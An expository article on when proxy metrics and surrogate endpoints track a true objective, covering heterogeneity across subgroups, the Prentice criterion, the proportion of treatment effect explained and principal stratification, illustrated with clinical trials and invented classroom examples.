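# When a proxy metric tracks the true objective in some subgroups but not in others

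## What a proxy metric is asked to do

A proxy metric is a quantity that people measure or try to improve in place of something they care about more but cannot observe quickly or cheaply enough. Cardiologists rely on blood pressure because a stroke may take decades to occur. AI companies often use one model to grade another's answers because human graders are slow and expensive. In medicine, where much of the theory comes from, a proxy is called a surrogate endpoint or surrogate marker.

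A proxy may track the true objective well for some people, tasks or kinds of intervention and badly for others, even when its average performance looks acceptable. How much this matters depends on what the proxy is for.

Suppose a teacher's objective, Y, is for her pupils to be able to hold a conversation in Spanish a year from now. A year is a long time to wait, so she uses a weekly vocabulary quiz as the proxy, S. She is considering an intervention, Z, which is a flashcard app, with Z = 1 for pupils who get the app and Z = 0 for pupils who do not. X is an observed characteristic of the pupils, such as whether they hear Spanish at home. Each pupil has four potential outcomes. S(0) and Y(0) are the quiz score and level of conversation the pupil would reach without the app, and S(1) and Y(1) are those the pupil would reach with it.

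The app's effect on one pupil's quiz score is S(1) − S(0), and its effect on that pupil's conversation is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe either difference, because a pupil either gets the app or does not. *Informed decision-making*, a review of surrogate endpoints in drug licensing, makes the same point about patients in a trial, who each have a potential outcome for each treatment, only one of which is observed. Random assignment makes it possible to estimate the average differences. For example, the mean score of pupils with the app minus the mean score of pupils without it estimates the average of S(1) − S(0), and the same subtraction works within any group the teacher can identify beforehand.

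### The arrhythmia trial

Heart attack survivors who have frequent premature heartbeats have a higher risk of sudden death, and certain drugs suppress those beats. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) reports that more than a quarter of a million patients a year in the United States received two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, when nobody knew whether suppressing the beats saved lives.

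The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing premature heartbeats with drugs would reduce deaths. It recruited patients with at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried the study drugs on each patient and checked with a portable heart recorder whether the beats subsided. The beats subsided in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients (75 percent), and the investigators randomly assigned these patients to continue a drug or take a placebo.

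The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) states that after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo, a relative risk of 2.5 (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Doctors had hoped the drugs would prevent deaths from arrhythmia and cardiac arrests, but arrhythmia deaths and nonfatal cardiac arrests totaled 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

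Here S is the rate of premature beats, Y is survival and Z is the drug. Lower S was associated with better survival and the drugs lowered S, yet the drugs killed people. Statisticians call this combination the surrogate paradox. Fleming and Powers think the likely reason is off-target effects, which are effects of a drug on the outcome that bypass the proxy.

### Three jobs

A cardiologist could use the rate of premature beats to estimate which survivors were at higher risk. For this use, S and Y only need to be correlated across people, whatever the reason. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), the glossary shared by American drug regulators and health researchers, calls a measurement used this way a prognostic biomarker. It reserves the term surrogate endpoint for a measurement that stands in for clinical benefit in a trial.

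Using S to judge whether an intervention helps takes more than a correlation between S and Y. The effect of Z on S has to predict the effect of Z on Y. As Fleming and Powers put it, "A correlate does not a surrogate make." One of the reasons they give is that S and Y may share a cause that the intervention does not affect. Pregnant women with HIV who have low counts of CD4 immune cells are more likely to infect their babies, but only because a high level of virus causes both. A drug that raised the cell count late in pregnancy would not change the level of virus, so it would not change the baby's risk. Cancer patients whose tumours shrink live longer, but this too may only mean that tumours shrink more often in stronger patients. The Spanish teacher has the same problem if keen pupils both learn their vocabulary and talk a lot, because an app that drills vocabulary does not make pupils keen.

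A proxy can also be poor at judging single cases and fairly good at comparing interventions. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five AI judges (language models that grade the outputs of AI systems) with human votes on about 4,000 pairwise contests among nine systems. Agreement on single verdicts was weak, with a median kappa of 0.217, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The judges' rankings of whole systems were closer to the human ranking. Without the least aligned judge, the median rank correlation was 0.778, which fell short of the study's threshold but corresponds to putting 32 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order as the human votes.

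Averaging could explain the gap. Random errors cancel out over thousands of contests, but a steady bias towards one system's style does not. The study found each judge's ranking compatible with purely random error, but notes that a ranking of nine systems does not show whether the error is random or systematic. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which discusses the evaluation of search systems, points out that a high rank correlation is easy to get when the systems differ widely in quality. Practitioners mostly want to compare a few strong systems of similar quality, and the paper treats whether AI judges can do that reliably as an open question.

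People also use a proxy as a target, searching repeatedly for whatever raises S. Evidence that S was a reliable way to judge past interventions covers only interventions devised for other reasons, and only the range of S they reached. A search for high S may produce different kinds of interventions and values of S outside that range. This is the usual explanation of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

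A well-documented case from kidney medicine is hematocrit, the share of blood volume taken up by red cells. It runs low in patients with kidney failure, and the hormone epoetin raises it. Schwab, Bolton and colleagues (1998), in *The Effects of Normal as Compared with Low Hematocrit Values*, assigned 1,233 dialysis patients with heart disease to doses that aimed at a hematocrit of either 42 or 30 percent. Within each group, patients with higher hematocrit died less often, so hematocrit still predicted survival during the trial. But 183 patients died in the group with the higher target and 150 in the other. The risk ratio for death or a first nonfatal heart attack was 1.3, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 1.9, so this result alone does not settle whether the higher target is harmful. *The normal hematocrit cardiac trial revisited* (2009) reports a meta-analysis of this trial and eight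 later ones, in which higher targets were associated with more deaths and more clotting events.

The mechanism remains unproven, but the use of a target may have contributed. If doctors raise the dose until the hematocrit reaches 42 percent, the patients whose blood responds least get the most drug.

A proxy can also fail as a target because its scores differ too little to guide the optimiser. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, against several reward models, whose scores steer the training of another model. One reward model was perfectly accurate, always scoring the better answer above the worse one, but it gave nearly the same score to all the answers the language model tended to produce. Training against it worked less well than training against less accurate reward models. Scores of 0.50 and 0.51 rank two answers in the same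 order as 0.2 and 0.9, but they push the training much less strongly towards the better answer.

### Whom or what a proxy may fail for

The most obvious subgroups are those that can be identified in advance, such as age bands, speakers of different languages or types of tumour. In the notation, these are values of X. With S and Y recorded for enough people in each group, checking the proxy group by group is straightforward. The obstacles are getting a large enough sample and thinking of the right group to check.

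People also differ in how their proxy would respond to the intervention. The app would raise some pupils' quiz scores and leave others' unchanged. No test can show which group a pupil belongs to, because a pupil who scores eight out of ten with the app might have scored eight without it. Frangakis and Rubin (2002), in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*, built a theory on such groups, which they call principal strata. Everyone in a stratum has the same pair S(0), S(1), and the intervention cannot move anybody from one stratum to another. *Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper on the difficulty of finding surrogate endpoints, therefore treats a stratum like a characteristic that people had before the trial, such as age, except that nobody can observe it.

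Unusually, the arrhythmia trial randomised only patients whose irregular beats had appeared to be suppressed during an initial period on the drugs. Some of them may just have had a quiet heart on the day of the recording, but the extra deaths still fell on a group selected because its proxy had responded. This largely rules out the argument that the drugs harmed only patients whose beats they failed to suppress, which a defender of the proxy could have made if everyone had been randomised.

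Finally, a proxy may hold for one class of intervention and fail for another, even in the same people. Fleming and Powers give the example of blood lipids, which had a good record as a proxy for heart disease when the drugs were statins. Torcetrapib, which works by another mechanism, improved lipids further when doctors added it to a statin, but its trial ended early because more patients taking it were dying. One suspected cause is a rise in blood pressure, which lipid levels do not capture.

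Blood pressure is a better-supported proxy, because researchers checked it separately for several classes of drug, in randomised trials with about 500,000 patients in total. Even so, effects on blood pressure predicted effects on stroke very well, heart attacks less well, and heart failure poorly. So a claim that a proxy works is incomplete unless it also names the objective. A definition in CISMeF's *Surrogate Endpoint*, an entry in a French index of medical terms, requires anyone who uses a surrogate to specify the endpoint it replaces, the class of intervention, and the population and state of disease.

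### When the drug varies and when the proxy varies

Treatment-effect heterogeneity means that an intervention works better in some groups than in others, which is not a flaw in the proxy. Proxy heterogeneity means that the proxy S stands in for the true objective Y better in some groups than in others. Either can produce a result in which the proxy improves in group A and stays flat in group B. The invented numbers below count points of benefit, scaled so that one point of S is worth one point of Y in group A.

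| | Effect on Y in A | Effect on S in A | Effect on Y in B | Effect on S in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment-effect heterogeneity: the drug works only in A, and the proxy registers this correctly | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Proxy heterogeneity: the drug works in both groups, and the proxy registers it only in A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Both rows have the same values in the two S columns. A regulator who saw only the proxy would therefore restrict the drug to group A in both cases. That is correct in the upper row, but in the lower row it denies group B a drug that works. More data on S would not help, however much was collected, because telling the two cases apart requires measuring Y in group B.

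Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Heterogeneous Mediation Effects in Survival Analysis via an Interpretable M-Learner Framework*, use a model that makes the distinction exact. Their outcome is survival time; for an ordinary numerical outcome the idea reduces to one line. Let e(x) be the effect of the intervention on the proxy in group x, b(x) the change in the objective that each point of the proxy brings there, and d(x) whatever the intervention does to the objective by other routes. Then

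effect on Y in group x = d(x) + b(x) · e(x).

If only e(x) differs between groups, the drug's effect varies and the proxy keeps up with it. If b(x) or d(x) differs, the same movement in S means different things for different people. In the lower row of the table, d is 0 in group A and 10 in group B. (Estimating b from data requires that nothing unmeasured drives both S and Y, and randomising Z does not guarantee that.)

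Real cases can be hard to classify. Li and colleagues illustrate varying surrogacy with gefitinib, a lung cancer drug that won accelerated approval in 2003 because tumours shrank in about 10.6 percent of patients. Later trials found no survival benefit overall, but in patients whose tumours carried a mutation in the EGFR gene, many more tumours shrank and survival clearly improved. Shrinkage and survival rose together in that group, however, which matches the upper row of the table. Showing that the proxy itself varied would require evidence that the same amount of shrinkage led to a smaller gain in survival in patients without the mutation, and the figures they cite do not include that. Li and colleagues concede that the drug's effect varied a great deal.

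A large diabetes trial, ACCORD (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes), gives a cleaner example. Its proxy was HbA1c, a blood measure of average sugar levels over recent months. Doctors aimed for normal values in the intensive arm and the usual, higher values in the standard arm. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (2008) reported 257 deaths in the intensive arm and 203 in the standard arm, a hazard ratio of 1.22. *Effects of randomization to intensive glucose control on adverse events* (2014) split the 10,251 participants at age 65. The gap in HbA1c between the arms was similar in both age groups, so e(x) was about the same, but the hazard ratio for cardiovascular death was 0.97 in the older group and 1.71 in the younger (P = 0.03).

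That P value is modest for a subgroup comparison, so the result deserves some caution. If the difference is real, the same improvement in the proxy came with more cardiovascular deaths among younger patients and no change among older ones. Dangerously low blood sugar, the obvious side effect to suspect, was more common in the older group, so it does not readily explain the pattern.

Proxies can also miss benefits. Interferon gamma cut recurrent serious infections by 70 percent in patients with chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder. Fleming and Powers note that the drug had no detectable effect on a laboratory measure of bacterial killing, which the trial's planners had seriously considered as the main endpoint. If the planners had used that measure, they would probably have discarded an effective drug.

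### Which evidence tests which job

An audit that compares S with Y in each group tests how well S estimates individual outcomes. Because it involves no intervention, it doesn't show whether raising S would raise Y. A randomised trial that records both shows how well S predicts Y within each arm, and comparing the arms shows whether this particular intervention moved both. Re-analysing the trial by subgroup does the same for each value of X, but with fewer patients in each comparison. Formal criteria for judging from a single trial whether S accounts for the effect on Y, including those that use principal strata, rely on assumptions that randomisation does not guarantee.

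A single trial tests only one or a few interventions, but researchers need data on many to find out whether they can use S to judge the next one. Meta-analyses of trials and archives of online experiments provide this data. Each intervention has an effect on S and an effect on Y, and researchers can measure how closely these effects are related across interventions. The result holds for the classes of intervention in the collection, but applying it to other classes is a guess.

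Testing a proxy as a target requires optimising against it and then measuring Y. Trials that treat patients to a target, like the hematocrit trial and ACCORD, do this at one or two settings and have to stop when patients are harmed. With AI systems, researchers can increase the optimisation step by step and measure Y at each step, well past the point where Y starts to fall.

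## Tests within a single trial: the Prentice criterion and the share of the effect explained

When a trial records both the proxy S and the objective Y, researchers can ask whether S alone would have been enough. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) defines S as a surrogate for Y if a test of whether the treatments differ in S is also a valid test of whether they differ in Y. This requires the treatments to differ in S exactly when they differ in Y.

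The definition requires a proxy to show only whether a treatment affects Y, not how large the effect is. It also applies only to the treatments being compared. For example, Prentice suggested that smoking histories might serve as a proxy in a trial of educational programmes to prevent lung cancer, but not in a trial of preventive drugs.

### Prentice's conditions

Prentice derived conditions that researchers can examine in trial data. He wrote them for the rate at which people die or fall ill over time. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, restated them for an outcome that either happens (Y = 1) or does not (Y = 0), which makes them easier to follow. The main one, usually called the Prentice criterion, is

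P(Y = 1 | S, Z) = P(Y = 1 | S).

In the Spanish teacher example, this means that someone who knows a pupil's quiz result learns nothing more about her chance of holding a conversation by finding out whether she had the app.

To see why this helps, split the probability of Y in each arm according to the value of S:

P(Y = 1 | Z = z) = Σ P(Y = 1 | S = s, Z = z) · P(S = s | Z = z), summed over the values s.

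Under the criterion, the first factor is the same in both arms. If the treatment also leaves the distribution of S unchanged, the second factor is the same too, and the arms cannot differ in Y. So any treatment that changes Y must also change the distribution of S. The criterion therefore rules out effects that bypass the proxy, such as the suspected off-target effects of the arrhythmia drugs.

The criterion can hold even when a treatment changes S but not Y. Prentice therefore also required that S predict Y, and he excluded treatments whose changes to S cancel out in their effect on Y. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, give an example of such cancelling. Their proxy has three values, at which the risk of the outcome is 20, 50 and 80 percent in both arms. Of the 500 people in each arm, 50, 300 and 150 have these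 values without the treatment, and 150, 100 and 250 have them with it. The treatment moves people from the middle value to both ends, but 56 percent of people in each arm have the outcome. The Prentice criterion holds exactly, yet a researcher who inferred an effect on Y from the large change in S would be wrong. Buyse and Molenberghs show that Prentice's conditions are equivalent to his definition of a surrogate when S and Y each have two values, but not in general.

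Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows how strict the criterion is. Suppose S is a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer and Y is death from the disease. Screening must make no difference to the death rate among women without an advanced diagnosis, so the definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough to include nearly every tumour that might kill. It must also make no difference among women with the diagnosis, so the definition has to be narrow enough that these tumours are equally deadly in screened and unscreened women. A definition that better meets one condition will tend to meet the other less well.

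Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding proxies that qualify, because S must have exactly the same relationship to Y under every treatment compared. He cited the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the intervention lowered blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking rates without the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease. One possible reason is that lowering a risk factor takes years to bring its full benefit and may never undo the earlier damage. Two people with the same cholesterol today could then face different risks if one of them has only just lowered it. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for reporting trials, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

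### The proportion of the effect explained

One practical difficulty is that the criterion claims the absence of a difference. If researchers compare people with equal S and find no significant difference in Y between the arms, the criterion may hold, or the trial may have been too small to detect a violation. Freedman and colleagues therefore proposed estimating how much of the effect S accounts for. The proportion of treatment effect explained is

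PTE = 1 − (effect of Z on Y with S held fixed) / (total effect of Z on Y).

"Held fixed" here means statistically adjusted for. The analyst compares people in different arms who have the same value of S. If the treatment's effect disappears in this comparison, PTE is 1.

One example is a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol. Over an average of 7.4 years, about 6.9 percent of men on the drug and 8.8 percent on placebo had a heart attack or died of heart disease. In the statistical model, the drug's effect was −0.261 before adjustment for cholesterol at one year and −0.131 after it, so the proportion of the treatment effect explained by cholesterol (PTE) was 0.50. The remaining effect was not statistically significant, so the data were consistent with the Prentice criterion. But the 95 percent confidence interval for PTE ran from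 0.07 to 5.91, which means cholesterol might have explained almost none of the benefit or all of it.

The interval is so wide because PTE is a ratio, and its denominator, the total effect, was only about twice its standard error. Values near zero were almost compatible with the data, and dividing by a number near zero gives enormous results. Freedman and colleagues calculated the chance of showing that PTE exceeds one half if S explains the whole effect and the adjusted and unadjusted estimates are as closely correlated as in the cholesterol trial. The chance is 39 percent when the total effect is two standard errors and 92 percent when it is four. The chance of showing that PTE exceeds three quarters is only 73 percent even when the total effect is eight standard errors.

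Buyse and Molenberghs met the same problem in a trial of interferon alfa for age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. The proxy was the loss of at least two lines on a reading chart after six months, and the objective was to avoid losing three lines after a year. The two losses were closely related, with an odds ratio of about 19. Interferon made patients' sight worse, raising the odds of both losses by nearly the same factor. Still, the estimated PTE was 0.45, with an interval from −0.30 to 4.35. The trial had 190 patients, and ten times as many in the same proportions would have narrowed the interval to 0.22–0.75. Buyse and Molenberghs add that if researchers could measure the effect on Y precisely enough to estimate PTE well, they would no longer need a surrogate.

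A larger trial would not keep PTE between 0 and 1, because its true value can lie outside that range. Taylor, Wang and Thiébaut (2005), in *Counterfactual Links to the Proportion of Treatment Effect Explained*, use a version for proxies and outcomes with two values:

PTE = δ · γ / τ.

Here δ is the treatment's effect on the share of people with S = 1, γ is the difference in Y between people with S = 1 and S = 0 in the untreated arm, and τ is the total effect on Y. If a drug helps through S but does some harm by another route, the total benefit τ is smaller than the benefit through S, and PTE exceeds 1. PTE is negative if the drug moves S in the wrong direction but helps patients anyway, or if S improves and Y gets worse, which is called the surrogate paradox. If τ is zero, PTE is undefined.

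Taylor and colleagues give conditions that keep PTE between 0 and 1. The treatment must not lower S, higher S must be associated with better Y in each arm, and people on the treatment must do at least as well as untreated people with the same S. They consider the last condition plausible but less likely than the others to hold everywhere.

PTE also depends on the scale used to measure the effect and on timing. If adjustment for S reduces an odds ratio from 7.4 to 2.7, PTE is 0.5 on the logarithmic scale that Freedman and colleagues used, but 0.73 on the scale of excess odds. *A Surrogate Measure for Time-Varying Biomarkers in Randomized Clinical Trials* applied a generalised version of PTE to viral load in HPTN 052, a trial of HIV treatment. The estimate rose from 0.18 in the second quarter after randomisation to 1.12 in the sixth.

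Noise in S can also lower the PTE. Freedman and colleagues warn that because a person's cholesterol varies from one reading to the next, adjusting for a single reading leaves part of the drug's effect unexplained, even if the Prentice criterion holds for the person's true level. A subgroup could therefore have a lower PTE because its proxy is noisier, not because its biology differs.

### Two subgroups that fail and pass when pooled

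The Prentice criterion and PTE both describe an average over everyone in the trial. Suppose half of the Spanish teacher's pupils hear Spanish at home, and let S be passing the quiz and Y being able to hold a conversation. In both groups, the app raises the share who pass from 30 to 50 percent. Without the app, 70 percent of those who pass and 20 percent of those who fail can hold a conversation. The effect through the quiz is (0.50 − 0.30) × (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points, in both groups.

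The app also affects conversation in another way. Pupils who hear Spanish at home start practising aloud with their families, which raises their scores by 5 points whatever their quiz result. The other pupils spend time on the app that they used to spend talking in class, which lowers their scores by 5 points.

| Pupils | Can converse, among those who fail (no app → app) | Can converse, among those who pass (no app → app) | Can converse, all (no app → app) | Total effect | PTE |
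|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish at home | 20% → 25% | 70% → 75% | 35% → 50% | 15 points | 67% |
| No Spanish at home | 20% → 15% | 70% → 65% | 35% → 40% | 5 points | 200% |
| Both groups pooled | 20% → 20% | 70% → 70% | 35% → 45% | 10 points | 100% |

The Prentice criterion fails in each group, since pupils with the same quiz result do better or worse depending on whether they had the app. It holds exactly in the pooled data because the two groups have the same distribution of quiz results in each arm. Each group therefore makes up half of the pupils at every quiz result, and the +5 and −5 average to zero. If the teacher used the quiz to predict the app's benefit, she would predict 10 points for everyone, which is too low for one group and twice the true value for the other.

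The pooled PTE would still be 100 percent even if the errors were much larger. For example, if the other route added 15 points in one group and subtracted 15 in the other, the app would leave pupils without Spanish at home 5 points worse off, even though their quiz results improved.

Testing more pupils would not reveal the problem, because the pooled criterion is true. The first check that Freedman and colleagues recommend, testing whether the treatment's remaining effect differs between values of S, would not reveal it either. That check is useful for detecting a different kind of cancelling, in which a treatment helps people with low S and harms people with high S. In the example, the remaining effect is the same at both quiz results and differs only between the two groups of pupils. The teacher can find this difference only if she has recorded who hears Spanish at home and compares the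 arms separately in each group.

*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) gives an example, with a binary proxy and a binary outcome, in which the Prentice criterion holds in the population but the surrogate paradox still occurs for individuals.

### Why people with equal S may not be comparable

So far we have assumed that a pupil who passes with the app is comparable to one who passes without it. Random assignment does not guarantee this. It makes the two arms alike at the start, but the app then affects who passes the quiz.

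Suppose each arm has 200 pupils, 80 of them keen on Spanish, and the teacher has no record of who is keen. The app works only by helping pupils pass the quiz. A pupil who is not keen and does not pass has a 10 percent chance of being able to converse. Passing adds 40 percentage points to that chance, and being keen adds another 40.

| | Keen pupils | Other pupils | Can converse |
|---|---|---|---|
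| Pass, no app | 50 | 0 | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Pass, app | 80 | 20 | 82 of 100 (82%) |
| Fail, no app | 30 | 120 | 27 of 150 (18%) |
| Fail, app | 0 | 100 | 10 of 100 (10%) |

Overall, 36 percent of pupils without the app can converse, compared with 46 percent of those with it. All of this 10-point effect occurs through the quiz result, so the true share explained is 100 percent. But among pupils with the same quiz result, the share who can converse is 8 points lower with the app, because fewer of those pupils are keen. The Prentice criterion therefore fails, and the calculated PTE is 180 percent.

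The same bias can hide a real failure. If the app also added 8 points by a route unrelated to the quiz, the two arms would match exactly at each quiz result. The teacher would calculate a PTE of 100 percent, although only 10 of the 18 points came through the quiz.

This objection applies to many methods besides PTE. Frangakis and Rubin argued that the standard ways of adjusting for something measured after treatment do not estimate causal effects. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) note that comparing people by their observed S does have a causal meaning if S is as good as random, given the treatment and what researchers know about each person. This condition fails for the keen pupils, because keenness affects both the quiz and conversation. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) points out that the Prentice criterion can likewise fail when S and Y share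 an unmeasured cause, even if the treatment affects Y only through S.

Frangakis and Rubin's solution was to compare people in the same principal stratum, meaning those who share the same pair S(0), S(1), rather than people with the same observed S. Other statisticians still compare people with the same observed S but try to make the comparison fair.

### Adjusting for what researchers know beforehand

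If the teacher records keenness before handing out the app, she can compare keen pupils with keen pupils. In the example, 90 percent of keen pupils who pass can converse in either arm, and 10 percent of the other pupils who fail. The apparent harm has disappeared. Recent papers, including *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (2026), accordingly state Prentice's condition in terms of both S and baseline characteristics X:

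P(Y = 1 | S, X, Z) = P(Y = 1 | S, X).

This version would also expose the cancelling groups, provided that X includes whether a pupil hears Spanish at home and the model lets the app's remaining effect differ between groups. A model that includes X but assumes the remaining effect is the same for everyone would still average +5 and −5 to zero.

Adjustment also requires comparable people in both arms. The 20 pupils who are not keen and pass with the app have no counterparts in the arm without it, so the trial cannot show how they would have done if they had passed without the app. The teacher can see this gap in her data, but she can't see whether she has measured everything that affects both the quiz and conversation. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* proves that the Prentice criterion holds if the treatment has no direct effect on Y and there are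 no unmeasured common causes, either of treatment and Y or of S and Y. Randomisation removes only common causes of treatment and Y. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, likewise note that randomising the treatment does not remove confounding between S and Y. They think the condition is more plausible when S consists of several relevant measurements, but researchers still have to justify it for each problem.

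Reading PTE as the share of the effect that the proxy accounts for requires further assumptions about mediation. In *Assessing Surrogate Heterogeneity in Real World Data Using Meta-Learners*, Knowlton and Parast (2025) estimate PTE as a function of patients' characteristics and state these assumptions in terms of potential outcomes. One is that among people with the same S(1) and the same baseline characteristics, S(0) carries no further information about Y(1). For the teacher, this means that among similar pupils who pass with the app, those who would have failed without it are just as likely to be able to converse as those who would have passed anyway. If she has not recorded keenness, this is false, because the pupils who would have passed anyway are all keen. Knowlton and Parast call the assumption strong and difficult to verify. No trial can check it, because nobody takes the quiz both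 with and without the app.

Taylor and colleagues illustrate a related assumption with an HIV trial in which the proxy is a rise in CD4 cells. If another medicine had raised the count of patients whose count fell on the new drug, their chance of survival would have to equal that of patients whose count rose on the new drug alone. Researchers could separate the two routes by blocking the proxy's effect on Y in randomly chosen patients within each arm, but Taylor and colleagues point out that researchers usually cannot manipulate the proxy.

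## Principal stratification: grouping people by how their proxy would respond

If pupils can only fail (0) or pass (1) the quiz, Frangakis and Rubin would sort them into four principal strata according to the pair S(0), S(1).

| Principal stratum (S(0), S(1)) | Quiz without the app | Quiz with the app |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | Fail | Fail |
| (0,1) | Fail | Pass |
| (1,0) | Pass | Fail |
| (1,1) | Pass | Pass |

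The app cannot move a pupil from one stratum to another, because it only determines which of her two results the teacher sees. Random assignment therefore divides each stratum between the arms by chance, just as it divides left-handed pupils, so within each stratum the difference in Y between the arms is a causal effect.

In (0,0) and (1,1), the app doesn't change the quiz result, so any effect on conversation must happen some other way. Frangakis and Rubin call S a principal surrogate if there is no such effect, that is, if people whose proxy stays the same have the same distribution of Y with and without the intervention. According to *Informed decision-making*, they call this requirement causal necessity, meaning that the intervention can affect the objective only if it affects the proxy.

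### Where the Prentice criterion and principal surrogacy disagree

The Prentice criterion compares people with the same observed S, while principal surrogacy compares people with the same pair of potential values of S. The two can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a morning class and an evening class each consist of three equally large strata, with nobody in (1,0). The table gives the percentage of pupils who can hold a conversation, first without the app and then with it.

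| | Fail either way (0,0) | Pass only with the app (0,1) | Pass either way (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning class | 20 → 30 | 40 → 60 | 70 → 80 |
| Evening class | 20 → 20 | 40 → 60 | 80 → 80 |

The teacher sees only who passed:

| | Fail, no app | Fail, app | Pass, no app | Pass, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning class | 30 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Evening class | 30 | 20 | 80 | 70 |

In the morning class, the pupils who fail without the app come equally from two strata, in which 20 and 40 percent can converse, so 30 percent of them can converse overall. The pupils who fail with the app all come from (0,0), where the app has raised the share who can converse from 20 to 30 percent. By a similar coincidence, 70 percent of those who pass can converse, with or without the app. The Prentice criterion therefore holds exactly, and the PTE is 100 percent. Yet pupils whose quiz result doesn't change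 gain 10 points, and they account for half of the class's total benefit.

In the evening class, the app benefits only pupils whose quiz result it improves, so the quiz is a principal surrogate. Yet among pupils with the same quiz result, those with the app average 10 points lower than those without it, and the PTE is 250 percent. The app harms nobody, but it lowers the average of both groups by moving the middle stratum from the failing group, where its members were the better speakers, to the passing group, where they are the weaker ones.

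### Causal sufficiency and the effect surface

Causal necessity is easy to satisfy if the intervention does nothing for Y at all. A useful proxy should also meet the converse requirement, causal sufficiency, which is that a large enough effect on S comes with an effect on Y. Gilbert and Hudgens (2008), in *Evaluating Candidate Principal Surrogate Endpoints*, bring both requirements together in what they call the causal effect predictiveness surface. For an outcome that either happens or does not, one version is

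CEP(s₀, s₁) = P(Y(1) = 1 | S(0) = s₀, S(1) = s₁) − P(Y(0) = 1 | S(0) = s₀, S(1) = s₁).

If S is a number, such as a quiz score out of ten, one can plot the effect on Y as a surface whose height depends on S(0) and S(1). Causal necessity means the height is zero along the diagonal, where S(0) = S(1), and causal sufficiency means it is not zero far enough from the diagonal. Ideally, the surface rises steadily with distance from the diagonal. For a pass-or-fail quiz, the surface reduces to three numbers per class, which are 10, 20 and 10 points in the morning class and 0, 20 and 0 in the evening class.

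In medical trials, a patient may fall ill or die before anyone measures the proxy. The definition in *Hard, harder, hardest* therefore covers only people who would still be at risk at that time whichever arm they were assigned to. Nobody can fully observe this trait either.

A treatment can improve a principal surrogate and still worsen the true outcome. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, show that this surrogate paradox can occur even when the proxy meets Frangakis and Rubin's definition. Changing one number in the evening class example shows how something like this can happen. Among pupils who pass only with the app, the share who can converse now falls from 40 to 30 percent instead of rising to 60. The pass rate still doubles, from a third to two thirds, and in both arms pupils who pass are still more likely to be able to converse than pupils who fail. But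 the share of the whole class that can converse falls from 46.7 to 43.3 percent.

Requiring Y to improve wherever S improves would exclude this case, but it's not enough if the app also makes some pupils fail. Suppose 30 percent of pupils pass only with the app, and it raises the share of them who can converse by 10 points. Another 20 percent pass only without the app, and it lowers the share of them who can converse by 30 points. The app does not affect the rest. Y moves in the same direction as S in every stratum, but the overall pass rate rises by 10 points while the overall share who can converse falls by 3 points.

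### Three explanations for the same records

Analysts can't observe the strata, so they often begin by assuming monotonicity, meaning that the intervention lowers nobody's S. Stratum (1,0) is then empty, and analysts can work out the sizes of the others. Pupils who pass without the app must belong to (1,1), pupils who fail with it must belong to (0,0), and the rest of the class belongs to (0,1). The assumption could be false, for example if the app distracts some pupils from their textbook.

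Even if it is true, monotonicity does not reveal the effects on Y. The morning class's records fit all of these accounts, again in percentages without and with the app:

| | Fail either way | Pass only with the app | Pass either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The morning class as described | 20 → 30 | 40 → 60 | 70 → 80 |
| The quiz is a principal surrogate | 30 → 30 | 30 → 70 | 70 → 70 |
| Pupils whose quiz improves converse worse | 0 → 30 | 60 → 40 | 70 → 100 |

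Each row gives the same four observed averages, 30 and 70 percent in both arms. Adding more pupils would not show which row is correct, because the rows match on everything a trial can record. An analyst who assumes nothing beyond monotonicity can only report bounds. The effects in (0,0) and (1,1) each lie between −30 and +30 points, and the effect in (0,1) lies between −20 and +100.

To get a single answer, many analysts add an assumption called principal ignorability. Zhang, Doss and Huling (2026), in *Estimation of heterogeneous principal effects under principal ignorability*, set it out for people with the same baseline characteristics. Take similar pupils who fail without the app. On average, those who would have passed with it must be as good at conversation as those who would have failed anyway. A matching condition applies to pupils who pass with the app. Under these assumptions and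 monotonicity, among pupils with the same characteristics,

effect in (0,0) = average Y of those who fail with the app − average Y of those who fail without it,

effect in (0,1) = average Y of those who pass with the app − average Y of those who fail without it,

effect in (1,1) = average Y of those who pass with the app − average Y of those who pass without it.

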